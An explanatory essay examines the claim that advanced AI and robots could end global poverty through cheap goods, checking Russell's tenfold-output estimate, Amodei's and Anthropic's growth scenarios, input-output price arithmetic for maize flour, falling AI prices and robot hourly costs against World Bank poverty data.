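# Advanced AI, cheap goods and global poverty: the argument and the growth models behind it

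## The argument in five steps and the measures it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that used to need human thought, such as writing, programming or planning. When it controls a robot, it can also do tasks that used to need human hands. Some AI researchers, company leaders and economists argue that AI and robots could eventually do most of the world's work at a small fraction of the cost of human labor. In their view, world output would then multiply, perhaps tenfold, and poverty would fall as a result. The argument has five steps.

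1. Machines become able to do most work, physical work included, far more cheaply than people can. The limiting case is full automation, the state in which machines can do every task that production needs at a cost no higher than people's.
2. Competition between sellers passes the lower cost on to buyers, so prices fall.
3. World output rises many times over.
4. The machines, or the goods they make, reach poor countries soon enough to matter to the people living there.
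5. Poor households have wages, property or transfers (money from a government, a charity or relatives) with which to buy the goods.

These are separate claims and need separate evidence. Output could rise tenfold with nearly all of the increase in a dozen countries. Goods could become very cheap in a town whose residents had just lost the wages they would have used to buy them. Steps 1 to 3 concern how much the world produces and at what cost, while steps 4 and 5 concern who ends up with the output. Economists use somewhat different measures for the two groups of steps.

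### Output, growth and doubling time

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year. Prices change from year to year, so economists compare years using real output, which values every year's goods at the prices of one fixed year. If an economy bakes 100 loaves at $1 each and, a year later, 110 loaves at $2 each, its GDP in current prices rises from $100 to $220, but its real output at first-year prices rises from $100 to $110.

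The same rule applies when prices fall. If machines halve the price of bread and bakeries sell the same number of loaves, GDP in current prices halves but real output doesn't change. So cheaper goods (step 2) and higher output (step 3) are different things, though one may well lead to the other.

*Are the Poorest Catching Up?*, a World Bank working paper by Cust, Collier and Rivera-Ballesteros (2023), puts world real GDP at $36 trillion in 1990 and $87 trillion in 2021, in 2015 dollars. The 2021 figure is 2.4 times the 1990 figure.

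Output per person is total output divided by population. In 2021, $87 trillion divided among about 7.9 billion people came to roughly $11,000 each. In 1990, $36 trillion divided among about 5.3 billion people came to roughly $6,800 each. Output per person therefore grew by a factor of only about 1.6, and population growth accounts for the rest of the increase in total output.

A growth rate is the constant yearly percentage change that would take the starting figure to the final one. Total output grew by 2.9% a year, since (87 ÷ 36)^(1/31) = 1.029, and output per person grew by about 1.6% a year.

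The doubling time is how long something takes to double at a given growth rate. It equals ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate as a fraction. For ordinary rates, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate is close enough. At 2.9% a year, for example, this gives 24 years. The shortcut is less accurate at very high rates, such as 30% a year, where economists start to call growth explosive. There it gives 2.3 years, while the exact answer is 2.6.

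A tenfold rise is about 3.3 doublings. It would take the world about 80 years at 2.9% growth a year, and a little under nine years at 30%. Individual countries have already grown more than tenfold. According to Cust and colleagues, output per person in China rose from $240 in 1960 to about $11,000 in 2021. That is a 46-fold rise, or five and a half doublings at about 11 years each.

Small differences in growth rates add up to very large differences in income over a generation. Cust and colleagues also list average growth in income per person from 1990 to 2019 by region. The last two columns below are calculated from their rates, assuming steady growth.

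| Region | Growth per person, a year | Doubling time | 2019 income as a multiple of 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.76% | 92 years | 1.2 |
| World | 1.57% | 44 years | 1.6 |
| South Asia | 2.85% | 25 years | 2.3 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 6.07% | 12 years | 5.5 |

The same growth rate also produces very different gains in dollars, because countries start from very different incomes. According to Apricitas' *Low-Income Countries are Falling Behind*, an article in an economics newsletter, output per person in the United States is about $73,000 a year, roughly 26 times the average for low-income countries, which puts that average at about $2,800. Growth of 2.5% therefore adds about $1,800 per person in the United States and about $70 in the average low-income country. Apricitas points out that Sierra Leone's economy would have to more than double to give its people the dollar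 gain that Americans get in a fairly normal year.

### Comparing money across countries

Comparisons between countries need one more correction, because a dollar exchanged at the market rate buys more in a poor country than in a rich one. Haircuts, housing and bus rides are not traded across borders, and they are cheap where wages are low. Purchasing power parity (PPP) converts currencies at rates that make a dollar buy the same basket of goods in every country.

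Suppose a basket of goods costs $10 in the United States and 400 shillings in a poorer country, so the PPP rate is 40 shillings to the dollar. If banks give 100 shillings to the dollar, a labourer who earns 120 shillings a day earns $1.20 at the bank rate but $3.00 at the PPP rate. The PPP figure is the better guide to the labourer's standard of living.

The figure of $3 a day is in PPP terms, so it already allows for lower prices in countries such as Malawi. Someone living on $3 a day there can buy about what $3 would buy in the United States. People often assume, wrongly, that it would buy much more.

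### Who is extremely poor

The World Bank, which compiles the global poverty figures, sets its extreme poverty line at $3.00 of consumption per person per day in 2021 PPP dollars. It intends the line to reflect how the poorest countries define poverty. The World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* converts the line into a monthly budget of $675 in 2026 prices for a family of six, the typical size of an extremely poor household. That is about $3.70 per person per day, and the extra 70 cents reflects the rise in prices since 2021.

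In June 2025 the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15, in 2017 prices, to $3.00. It also updated the PPP rates and some of the household surveys behind its estimates. Together these changes raised the estimated number of extremely poor people in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million. The increase came from the new measurements, not from people becoming poorer. This is a good reason to check which line and data any poverty count uses, especially in forecasts made before the change.

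In its latest update, from September, the World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world's population, were extremely poor in 2024, the most recent year with enough surveys. It projects 9.8% for 2026, and its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) gives the number for that year as 811 million. This number is a projection from forecasts of economic growth, not a survey result, and figures published a few weeks before the September update put it at 826 million. Differences of 10 or 20 million between sources mostly reflect the date of the data.

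Extreme poverty has fallen greatly since 1990, when around 2.3 billion people were extremely poor, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview. In China alone, the number fell from a billion in 1990 to almost none by 2015, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. Since then, progress has nearly stopped. The global rate is about where it was in 2019, and if growth continues at the past decade's rates, the World Bank expects more people to be in extreme poverty in 2030 than today.

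Most people who are still extremely poor live in Sub-Saharan Africa. Our World in Data, a research site that republishes the World Bank's estimates, reports that 43% of people in the region are extremely poor this year. In South Asia the share is under 2%, though more than 80% of South Asians live on between $3 and $10 a day. The only other region with a rate above 5% is the Bank's grouping of the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, where poverty is rising.

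The World Bank's *How has the profile of extreme poverty changed over the last decade?* describes the extremely poor in 2023. Seven in ten lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, and nearly three-quarters lived in the countryside. Rural Africa had a tenth of the world's population but more than half of its extremely poor people. Some 46% of all extremely poor people were children under 15, which matters for step 5 because these children do not earn a living and depend on what the adults in their household bring in.

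The average extremely poor person consumes well below the $3-a-day line. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* puts the average at $1.95 a day in 2026, against $22 for the world. It also notes that average consumption worldwide has risen by about 70% since 1990, while that of the extremely poor has barely moved from $1.80. But the 1990 and 2026 averages cover different people, and anyone who gets past $3 leaves the group, so its average could never exceed $3 however fast people were escaping poverty. The average is therefore a sound measure of how deep the remaining poverty is, but a much weaker guide to how poor people have fared over time.

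How do they make a living? Mostly by farming, and mostly without an employer. Gill (2026), in *Jobs for the next generation*, a World Bank presentation, gives these shares of workers at each level of consumption:

| | Under $3.00 a day | Over $8.30 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Work in agriculture | 62% | 9% |
| Work in industry | 18% | 28% |
| Work in services | 21% | 63% |
| Self-employed or in a household business | 70% | 24% |

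The World Bank finds that adults in poor households are only six percentage points less likely than other adults to have a job or farm, but they earn far less. It estimates that raising poor workers' earnings to those of comparable workers who are not poor could cut extreme poverty by nearly half, whereas raising employment in poor households to 75% of working-age adults would cut it by a fifth. For nearly all of these households, the ability to work is their only productive asset. Few have savings, shares or buildings that would pay them an income if that ability lost its value.

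The World Bank estimates that people in extreme poverty spend about two-thirds of their resources on food. The Bank's researchers used household surveys in 71 countries to work out how the food share falls as consumption rises, then took the share at the consumption level of the extremely poor. A different calculation gives a similar share. Our World in Data's *Share of population that cannot afford a calorie sufficient diet* (2026) uses a figure of 37% for what the second-poorest fifth of people in low-income countries spend on needs other than food, which leaves 63% for food.

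### Two routes to the same purchasing power

Purchasing power is money income divided by the price level, so it can rise because income rises or because prices fall. The average extremely poor person has $1.95 a day and could reach the $3.00 line either way.

If prices stay the same and income rises by 54%, from $1.95 to $3.00, the person can buy the $3.00 basket. If income stays at $1.95 and every price falls by 35%, the same basket costs $1.95, so the person can buy it then too. A combination also works, such as about 24% more income and prices about 19% lower.

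Halving every price is worth as much as doubling income, and a 90% fall in prices is worth as much as a tenfold rise in income. The percentage changes in prices and income differ because they start from different bases.

In practice prices do not all fall together, so the gain in purchasing power depends on how much of the budget goes on the goods that became cheaper. The person spends two-thirds of the $1.95 on food, which is about $1.30, and $0.65 on everything else. If the price of food halves and nothing else changes, the same purchases cost $1.30 instead of $1.95, and purchasing power rises by 50%. If instead the price of everything except food halves, they cost about $1.63, and purchasing power rises by 20%.

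The lower-price route also depends on the $1.95 still coming in. A family that buys all its food gains from cheaper maize, but one that lives by selling maize earns less when the price halves, and is better off only if the other things it buys fall enough in price to make up for the loss.

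## The estimate that AI could raise world output tenfold

The most quoted figure for step 3 comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book mainly about keeping advanced AI under human control, he argues that AI could bring everyone on Earth a comfortable living standard. That would take almost a tenfold rise in world output, a gain he values at about $13,500 trillion.

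### Everything as a service

Russell's argument starts with travel. In the seventeenth century, a journey from Europe to Australia and back would have taken years of planning and a vast sum of money, and might well have killed the traveller. Today someone can book a trip to Melbourne for next week on a phone, because airlines sell transport as a service. Russell expects general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can quickly learn almost any task that people do well, to turn everything into a service. Someone who wanted a bridge would no longer need to hire engineers, contractors and subcontractors, because software agents and robots with the knowledge and skills of the whole human race would design and build it.

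People cannot, on average, consume more than they produce, so AI can make everyone richer only by raising output per person. Russell gives the example of self-driving taxis. If ten people can manage 1,000 cars, each of them produces a hundred times as much transport as a driver with one car. The same could happen in the factories that make the cars and the mines that supply the metal. Some iron-ore mines in northern Australia already run with almost no workers on site.

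But transport also depends on vehicles and energy, so a hundredfold gain in transport per worker would not by itself raise total transport a hundredfold. Ten times as many taxi rides would still need roughly ten times as many cars, and the energy to run them. Russell answers that machines would make those too, but his calculation doesn't include how many machines that would take or how fast their number could grow.

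Russell also says that the tenfold rise does not depend on new inventions, only on AI using existing technology "more effectively and at greater scale". This assumption is cautious for rich countries but strong for poor ones, because much of this technology is decades old and still hasn't reached them.

### Checking the arithmetic

Russell sets the target at the 88th percentile of income in the United States, a level he admits is somewhat arbitrary. The book's endnotes put that at $100,000 a year in 2016, when world GDP per person was $10,133. With a world population of about 7.5 billion, the sums are:

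- Actual output: 7.5 billion × $10,133 = $76 trillion a year
- Target output: 7.5 billion × $100,000 = $750 trillion a year
- Gain: $674 trillion a year

The arithmetic is correct, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. The $100,000 is what a well-off American receives in a year, while the $10,133 is an average over everyone, including children. Giving every person $100,000 would mean $400,000 for a family of four. Even the United States produces only about $73,000 per person.

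The $10,133 is also measured at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, world output per person in 2016 was roughly $16,000, so the target is closer to a sixfold than a tenfold rise in actual goods and services.

To get from $674 trillion a year to $13,500 trillion, Russell uses net present value, the value today of a stream of future payments. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year, because its owner can invest it in the meantime. At a discount rate of 5%, a dollar due in one year is worth 95 cents today (1 ÷ 1.05), and a dollar due in 20 years is worth 38 cents. Net present value is the sum of all the future payments after this reduction. If the same amount A arrives every year for ever, the sum has a simple form:

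A/1.05 + A/1.05² + A/1.05³ + … = A/0.05 = 20 × A

Twenty times $674 trillion is $13,480 trillion, which Russell rounds to $13,500 trillion.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The headline figure assumes that the whole gain arrives in the first year and lasts for ever. In an endnote, Russell reduces the value to $9,400 trillion if the growth is phased in over ten years and to $6,800 trillion if it takes 20. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, gives all three figures in the main text. If output grew at a steady percentage rate from $76 trillion to $750 trillion, the value would be about $10,000 trillion for a ten-year rise and $7,400 trillion for a 20-year rise, so Russell's two lower figures are about right.

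A delay matters more. If nothing changes for 20 years and the full gain then arrives at once, the value is $13,480 trillion divided by 1.05²⁰, or about $5,100 trillion. The discount rate also makes a large difference, as this table of net present values shows.

| Discount rate | Gain starts at once | Gain starts after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $22.5 quadrillion | $12.4 quadrillion |
| 5% | $13.5 quadrillion | $5.1 quadrillion |
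| 7% | $9.6 quadrillion | $2.5 quadrillion |

Russell measures the gain against a world whose output stays at $76 trillion for ever. But at its recent growth of 2.9% a year, world output would reach $750 trillion in about 80 years anyway. If only the gap between that path and $750 trillion counts as AI's contribution, its value at a 5% discount rate is about $11.7 quadrillion if the gain starts at once, and $3.6 quadrillion if it starts after 20 years.

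The net present value is also the same whether everyone shares the extra $674 trillion a year or a few million people keep it all. In Russell's example everyone reaches $100,000 because he defines the target that way. The calculation therefore gives no evidence for steps 4 and 5, which concern whether the gains reach poor countries and poor households.

### How long a tenfold rise would take

The $13.5 quadrillion is the value of reaching a target, and Russell doesn't estimate how likely the world is to reach it, or when. He offers the sum as a rough value for human-level AI if everybody ends up comfortably off, and he calls the figures "made-up numbers" unless someone can explain how AI would bring that about. The 2022 essay adds reasons why it might not. Companies, elites or countries may hoard the technology, economic incentives may slow its spread, and land, human attention and perhaps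 raw materials may become relatively more expensive.

At an annual growth rate g, output takes ln 10 ÷ ln(1 + g) years to rise tenfold. Russell points out that output per person rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010, which works out at about 1.2% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses a threshold of 30% a year for explosive growth.

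| Growth a year | Years to a tenfold rise | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 190 | World output per person, 1820 to 2010 |
| 2% | 116 | Roughly the long-run growth of US output per person |
| 5% | 47 | Roughly the growth of world output from 1950 to 1973 |
| 18% | 14 | A growth model in which machines can build more machines |
| 30% | 9 | Davidson's threshold for explosive growth |

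These times start when growth reaches the given rate, so any wait for the technology comes on top.

### Who repeats the claim, and who varies it

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is the AI company's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks. A section on the benefits of AGI repeats the tenfold rise and the $13,500 trillion, crediting Russell's 2022 essay, and makes no estimate of its own. It leaves out the lower figures for a gradual rise.

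Google DeepMind's paper also cites research suggesting that each dollar spent on innovation brings society at least $4, and notes that people in richer countries tend to live longer and are more likely to be able to read. This evidence supports the view that growth is good for people and that research pays for itself, but it is little help in judging whether AI could multiply output by ten. The paper cites another estimate that world output in 2100 would be 56% higher if every child gained basic skills in school, which is an enormous gain by the standards of ordinary policy but far short of tenfold.

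In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "dream scenario" in which developing countries grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the natural spread of technologies that AI had helped to develop. For the first half, Amodei points to the East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, and suggests that governments advised by AI could match or beat that record.

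The estimate is weakest where it adds its two halves together. East Asia grew partly by adopting foreign technology, so the 10% from better decisions probably already includes some of the 10% from the spread of technology. Amodei offers no model that would separate them.

Amodei also says that 20% growth would bring Sub-Saharan Africa to China's current output per person in five to ten years. He puts the region's output at about $2,000 per person, which would grow to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten. China was at about $11,000 in 2021, so ten years is roughly right and five is much too short. The region's population growth of about 2.5% a year would add a year or more.

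Amodei expects the same growth to take much of the rest of the developing world past today's US output of about $75,000 per person. At that rate, only countries that already produce about $12,000 or more per person would reach $75,000 within ten years.

Amodei is less sure about growth than about science. He writes that he is "hopeful, though not confident" about unprecedented growth in developing countries, and he mentions corruption, weak institutions and the difficulty automation could create for countries that have not yet industrialised. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes more generally that sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year "may be possible". He cites *Machines of Loving Grace* for this, although the 20% there was a best case for developing countries. The 2026 essay gives no model either.

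In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. The title refers to the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. If someone's money income stayed the same, their purchasing power would rise by 41% a year and reach ten times its starting level in under seven years. That is faster than Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Altman didn't offer a growth model, and the history of computer chips is weak evidence about housing, which needs land as well as work.

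### The model behind Anthropic's figure for 2030

The most recent of these statements does come from a model. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP* (2026), Jack Clark said at the October 2026 annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that AI could raise US output from about $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this "seems very outlandish". The figure comes from the highest of three scenarios in *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive website that Anthropic published in September.

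| Scenario | US output in 2030, at 2025 prices | Difference from 2030 without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | +32.4% |

All three rows imply that US output without AI would be about $33.5 trillion in 2030. So about $3.5 trillion of the $14 trillion rise is ordinary growth and about $11 trillion comes from AI, though the news report attributes the whole rise to AI.

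Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe the model behind the website in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In this task model, output requires many tasks, and people or machines do each one, whichever is cheaper. The user chooses how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks it creates for people. The model then calculates the effect on output, wages and employment.

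In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and output is growing by 15% a year by then. The $44 trillion increase follows from those assumptions, and the model can't show whether they will come true. Korinek and colleagues write that the scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them, but International Business Times reported that an Anthropic model "predicts" the increase.

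Some economists who commented on a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. But more than one thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress, and Korinek and colleagues agree that their figure for this effect is probably too low. They also asked 10,980 US adults how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it. Anthropic reports that the typical respondent's answers imply output 10% higher in 2030 than without AI, which is close to the substantial scenario, and that about one in ten held views in line with the extreme scenario.

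Even in the extreme scenario, output is 32% above the path without AI, about two-fifths of one doubling, while Russell's tenfold rise would take 3.3 doublings. If growth stayed at 15% a year, the US economy would grow tenfold in about 16 years, but Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. Their model covers only the effects of AI on cognitive tasks, and they say they stop there mainly because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Russell's tenfold rise depends on robots that can build, farm and mine, so the model cannot be used to test it.

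## How cheap machine labour lowers the price of goods

A firm's price has to cover labour, energy, materials, land and machines, and the rest is its profit margin. Cheap machine labour cuts the labour cost directly. It also cuts some of the other costs, because producing fertiliser, tractors and electricity takes labour too. But lower costs reach buyers only if competition forces prices down, and some costs, such as land, depend little on labour.

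### The price of a bag of maize flour

Suppose a bag of maize flour sells for $1, split as in the first column of figures below (the shares are illustrative). The next column shows the price if machines do the work on the farm and in the mill at a tenth of the cost of people. The last column shows the price if the same also happens at every firm further back in the supply chain.

| Part of the price | Today | Farm and mill labour 90% cheaper | All labour 90% cheaper |
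|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 35¢ | 3.5¢ | 3.5¢ |
| Energy and fertiliser | 25¢ | 25¢ | 10¢ |
| Machines | 15¢ | 15¢ | 6¢ |
| Land | 15¢ | 15¢ | 15¢ |
| Profit margin | 10¢ | 10¢ | 10¢ |
| Total | 100¢ | 68.5¢ | 44.5¢ |

Suppose a bag of flour sells for $1, and 35 cents of that pays for labour on the farm and in the mill. If robots, software and power replace the workers for 90% less, the 35 cents falls to 3.5 cents. The other 65 cents of the price doesn't change, so the flour becomes only about a third cheaper.

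The last column needs one more assumption. Suppose that out of every dollar the makers of fertiliser, fuel and machines charge, 40 cents pays their own workers, 40 cents buys supplies and equipment from other firms, and 20 cents goes to profit margins and to the owners of land, gas fields and mines. Suppose too that their suppliers split each dollar in the same way, and so on back to the mine. The flour's 40 cents of energy, fertiliser and machines then contains 16 cents of labour one step back, 6.4 cents two steps back, and less at each further step:

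16 + 6.4 + 2.56 + … = 16 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 26.7 cents

Adding the 35 cents of labour on the farm and in the mill brings the total labour in a dollar of flour to 61.7 cents. Making all of it 90% cheaper takes 55.5 cents off the price. Doing this only on the farm and in the mill lowers the price to 68.5 cents. Automating their direct suppliers makes the largest further cut, to 54.1 cents, and automating those suppliers' own suppliers lowers the price to 48.3 cents.

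Economists do this calculation for whole countries with input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other industry. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used it in 1945 to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses the US government's tables for 2017, the most recent set, which cover 402 industries.

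In the usual notation, A is the table of inputs that each industry needs per unit of output, v is each industry's own cost per unit for labour, land and profit, and p is the list of prices. A price is the industry's own cost plus what it pays its suppliers, so

p = v + pA, which gives p = v + vA + vA² + vA³ + …

Here vA is the cost that direct suppliers add, and vA² is the cost that their suppliers add. The sum for the flour is the same series with the number 0.4 in place of the table.

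Savings from earlier stages of production would take years to reach buyers. A farmer who bought a tractor last year has already paid the wages that went into it, and benefits from cheaper tractors only when it wears out. Binder even expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors in robots and automated factories would bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

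Even if every hour of work cost nothing, the flour would still cost 38.3 cents. Of this, 15 cents is the farm's land, 10 cents is the profit margin, and 13.3 cents is the margins and resource rents (payments to owners of things like gas fields) included in the prices of fertiliser, fuel and machines. Land is a fixed factor, meaning nobody can produce more of it, and its rent might well rise if a richer world wanted more meat, bigger houses and more solar farms. If the rent doubled, the flour in the last column would cost 59.5 cents, and the total saving would be about 40% instead of 55%.

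Other raw materials matter less. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of US output, so even large increases in mining costs would do little to slow growth. A chair or a phone needs hardly any land, so its price could fall much further than that of flour or a house. People would then spend a growing share of their money on whatever stayed expensive.

The difference between the two columns is large for poor households that buy their food rather than sell it for a living. People in extreme poverty live on an average of $1.95 a day and spend two-thirds of it on food. If all food became a third cheaper and nothing else changed, that $1.95 would buy what costs about $2.50 now. If food became 55% cheaper, it would buy what costs about $3.10 now, just above the extreme poverty line.

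### When AI work sells near its running cost

Sellers pass on most of a cost saving only when they face competition. Suppose an AI system can prepare a tax return with 50 cents' worth of computing, and an accountant charges $200. If only one company has such a system, it can charge $150 and still win the accountant's customers. If ten companies have one, each can gain customers by undercutting the others, which pushes the price down to a little above 50 cents. Tax preparation is then a commoditised AI service, meaning that many suppliers sell an interchangeable product at close to its running cost.

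The price of AI work has been falling quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives an example from a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

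The price falls by 66% a quarter just after AI first reaches a given score, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. This is what we would expect from the tax-return example, though the price data alone aren't enough to separate the two causes.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of AI that achieves a given test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to separate the effect of competition from that of efficiency gains, and attributes about a threefold fall a year to efficiency.

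Open-weight models also limit what anyone can charge for an older ability. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks people overstate this threat to the leading companies, whose newer models are also becoming much cheaper to run at any given level of performance (*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, 2026). They disagree about which companies will make the sale, but the price of a fixed task falls for the buyer either way.

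Broader measures of AI prices have fallen more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) cites an index by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that adjusts the prices of AI models for their quality. It fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. This figure and Roodman's cover different periods and measure different things. Roodman followed the cheapest model that reached a fixed score, while the OECD index covers models of many types and abilities. A firm that needs the same invoices read every year can cut its bill by switching to the cheapest adequate model, while a firm that always buys the newest model gets better work but may not pay less.

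There are other reasons to be careful with the 13-fold figure. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. A reader of their summary commented that finished work also needs retries, checks and often a person's approval, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly. Another, Nils Lehr, pointed out that AI companies have lost large sums of investors' money, so part of the fall may be a subsidy to users.

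AI suppliers also have large up-front costs to recover. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and the running cost at $0.9 billion a year. Spread over ten years, a long life for computer equipment, the up-front cost is $3.8 billion a year, about four times the running cost. An owner who charged only enough to cover electricity and staff would therefore eventually go bankrupt. Firms with idle machines may still accept such a price for a while, because some income is better than none. When computing is scarce, the price can stay well above the full cost.

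In November 2026, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications. Epoch AI also notes that most spending on AI hardware goes to the chip designer Nvidia, which earns relatively high margins. Income beyond the cost of supplying the models, chips, data centres or robots is called AI rents. These rents have not stopped the price of computing from falling. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its 2016 predecessor, after inflation, but does about 200 times as much work, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. If a seller's costs are falling, it can lower its prices and still keep a wide margin.

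Cheap AI software alone does little to lower the price of flour. If office work accounts for 5 of the 35 cents of farm and mill labour in a $1 bag, free software that did this work would cut the price by only 5%, plus any savings earlier in the supply chain. Most of the other 30 cents pays for manual work, which needs robots to automate.

### What robots can do in 2026

Factories have used robots for decades. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, after factories added more than 600,000 that year. The federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) reports an 11% rise in installations in the United States, with food companies among the main reasons. Most industrial robots are fixed arms that repeat one programmed movement. Binder argues that such machines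 have long been stronger and more precise than people but lacked the ability to see and decide. He thinks AI will give them that ability, and mentions systems that can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

Humanoid robots are the best-known attempt to build a general-purpose worker. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But about 70% of them went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026), an article in a trade magazine for personnel managers. About 30% went into real work, up from 16% in 2025.

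The jobs are narrow. Digit, a robot from the US company Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia, a small volume for a large distribution centre. At a BMW car plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in 11 months. In a Chinese logistics centre, Robotera's robots began at about 100 items an hour and needed six months of adjustment to reach a skilled worker's 1,200, according to *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The article adds that nobody has counted the cost of the engineers' time.

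These cases show that a robot can match a person at one task after a lot of preparation. They are weak evidence about a farm or a building site, where the work changes every hour. The consultancy Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to use humanoid robots at full production scale in factories and supply chains by 2028. Tesla has started making its Optimus robot and plans to sell it to other companies around the end of 2027.

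### What a robot costs per hour

Estimates of the hourly cost of a robot run from $2 to more than $35, according to Minevich (2026) in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, a commentary written with Navin Chaddha. The $2 estimate, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers only energy, software, network access and maintenance, and leaves out the price of the robot itself. The bank JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12. At early industrial sites, the reported cost is more than $35 because the robots stand idle much of the time and need a lot of supervision.

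A robot's hourly cost depends on how many hours it works. By Agility's own figures, a Digit robot costs about $200,000 to buy, $20,000 to install and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or $400,000 over five years. That is $40 an hour if it works one shift of 2,000 hours a year, and $20 an hour if it works two. Agility compares this with a worker who costs about $30 an hour, so the robot is cheaper only if it works more than about 2,700 hours a year.

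In its sales case, Agility assumes the robot works 120 hours a week for five years, or about 31,000 hours, which brings the cost down to $13 an hour. The company says a customer would then recover the price of the robot in 1.1 years. Huxiu points out that this leaves out installation, software and maintenance, which would extend the payback period to about 1.4 years.

The weak point in the sales case is the number of hours it assumes each robot will work. Agility's robots have so far worked about 65,000 hours at nine customers' sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). The sales case expects about two robots to work that many hours. Huxiu also found no customer that had published a robot's price, working hours, need for human help and actual savings together for a single project. Robots may also be slower than people. JPMorgan estimates that it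 currently takes about two humanoids to do one worker's job, which doubles the cost of the work.

Robots will probably get cheaper. Binder expects a humanoid made in the same numbers as cars to cost tens of thousands of dollars, because it uses similar parts. If a $30,000 robot did the work of a $30-an-hour worker around the clock, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Sellers reports that the average humanoid shipped in early 2026 already cost about $29,600, though most went to labs and exhibitions. But the materials alone for the previous version of Digit, another humanoid, cost $125,000, according to the newspaper column *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026). Customers for the new version will pay $100,000 a year per robot.

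The table compares these costs with wages. The $3 figure is an optimistic estimate. It spreads Binder's $30,000 over Agility's 31,000 hours and adds Roland Berger's $2 an hour for running costs.

| Robot or worker | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Digit, one shift a day | $40 |
| Digit, two shifts a day | $20 |
| Digit, 120 hours a week | $13 |
| JPMorgan's estimate for a humanoid | $10 to $12 |
| $30,000 robot, 120 hours a week | $3 |
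| US worker in Agility's comparison | $30.50 |
| Worker on $2,000 a year | $1 |

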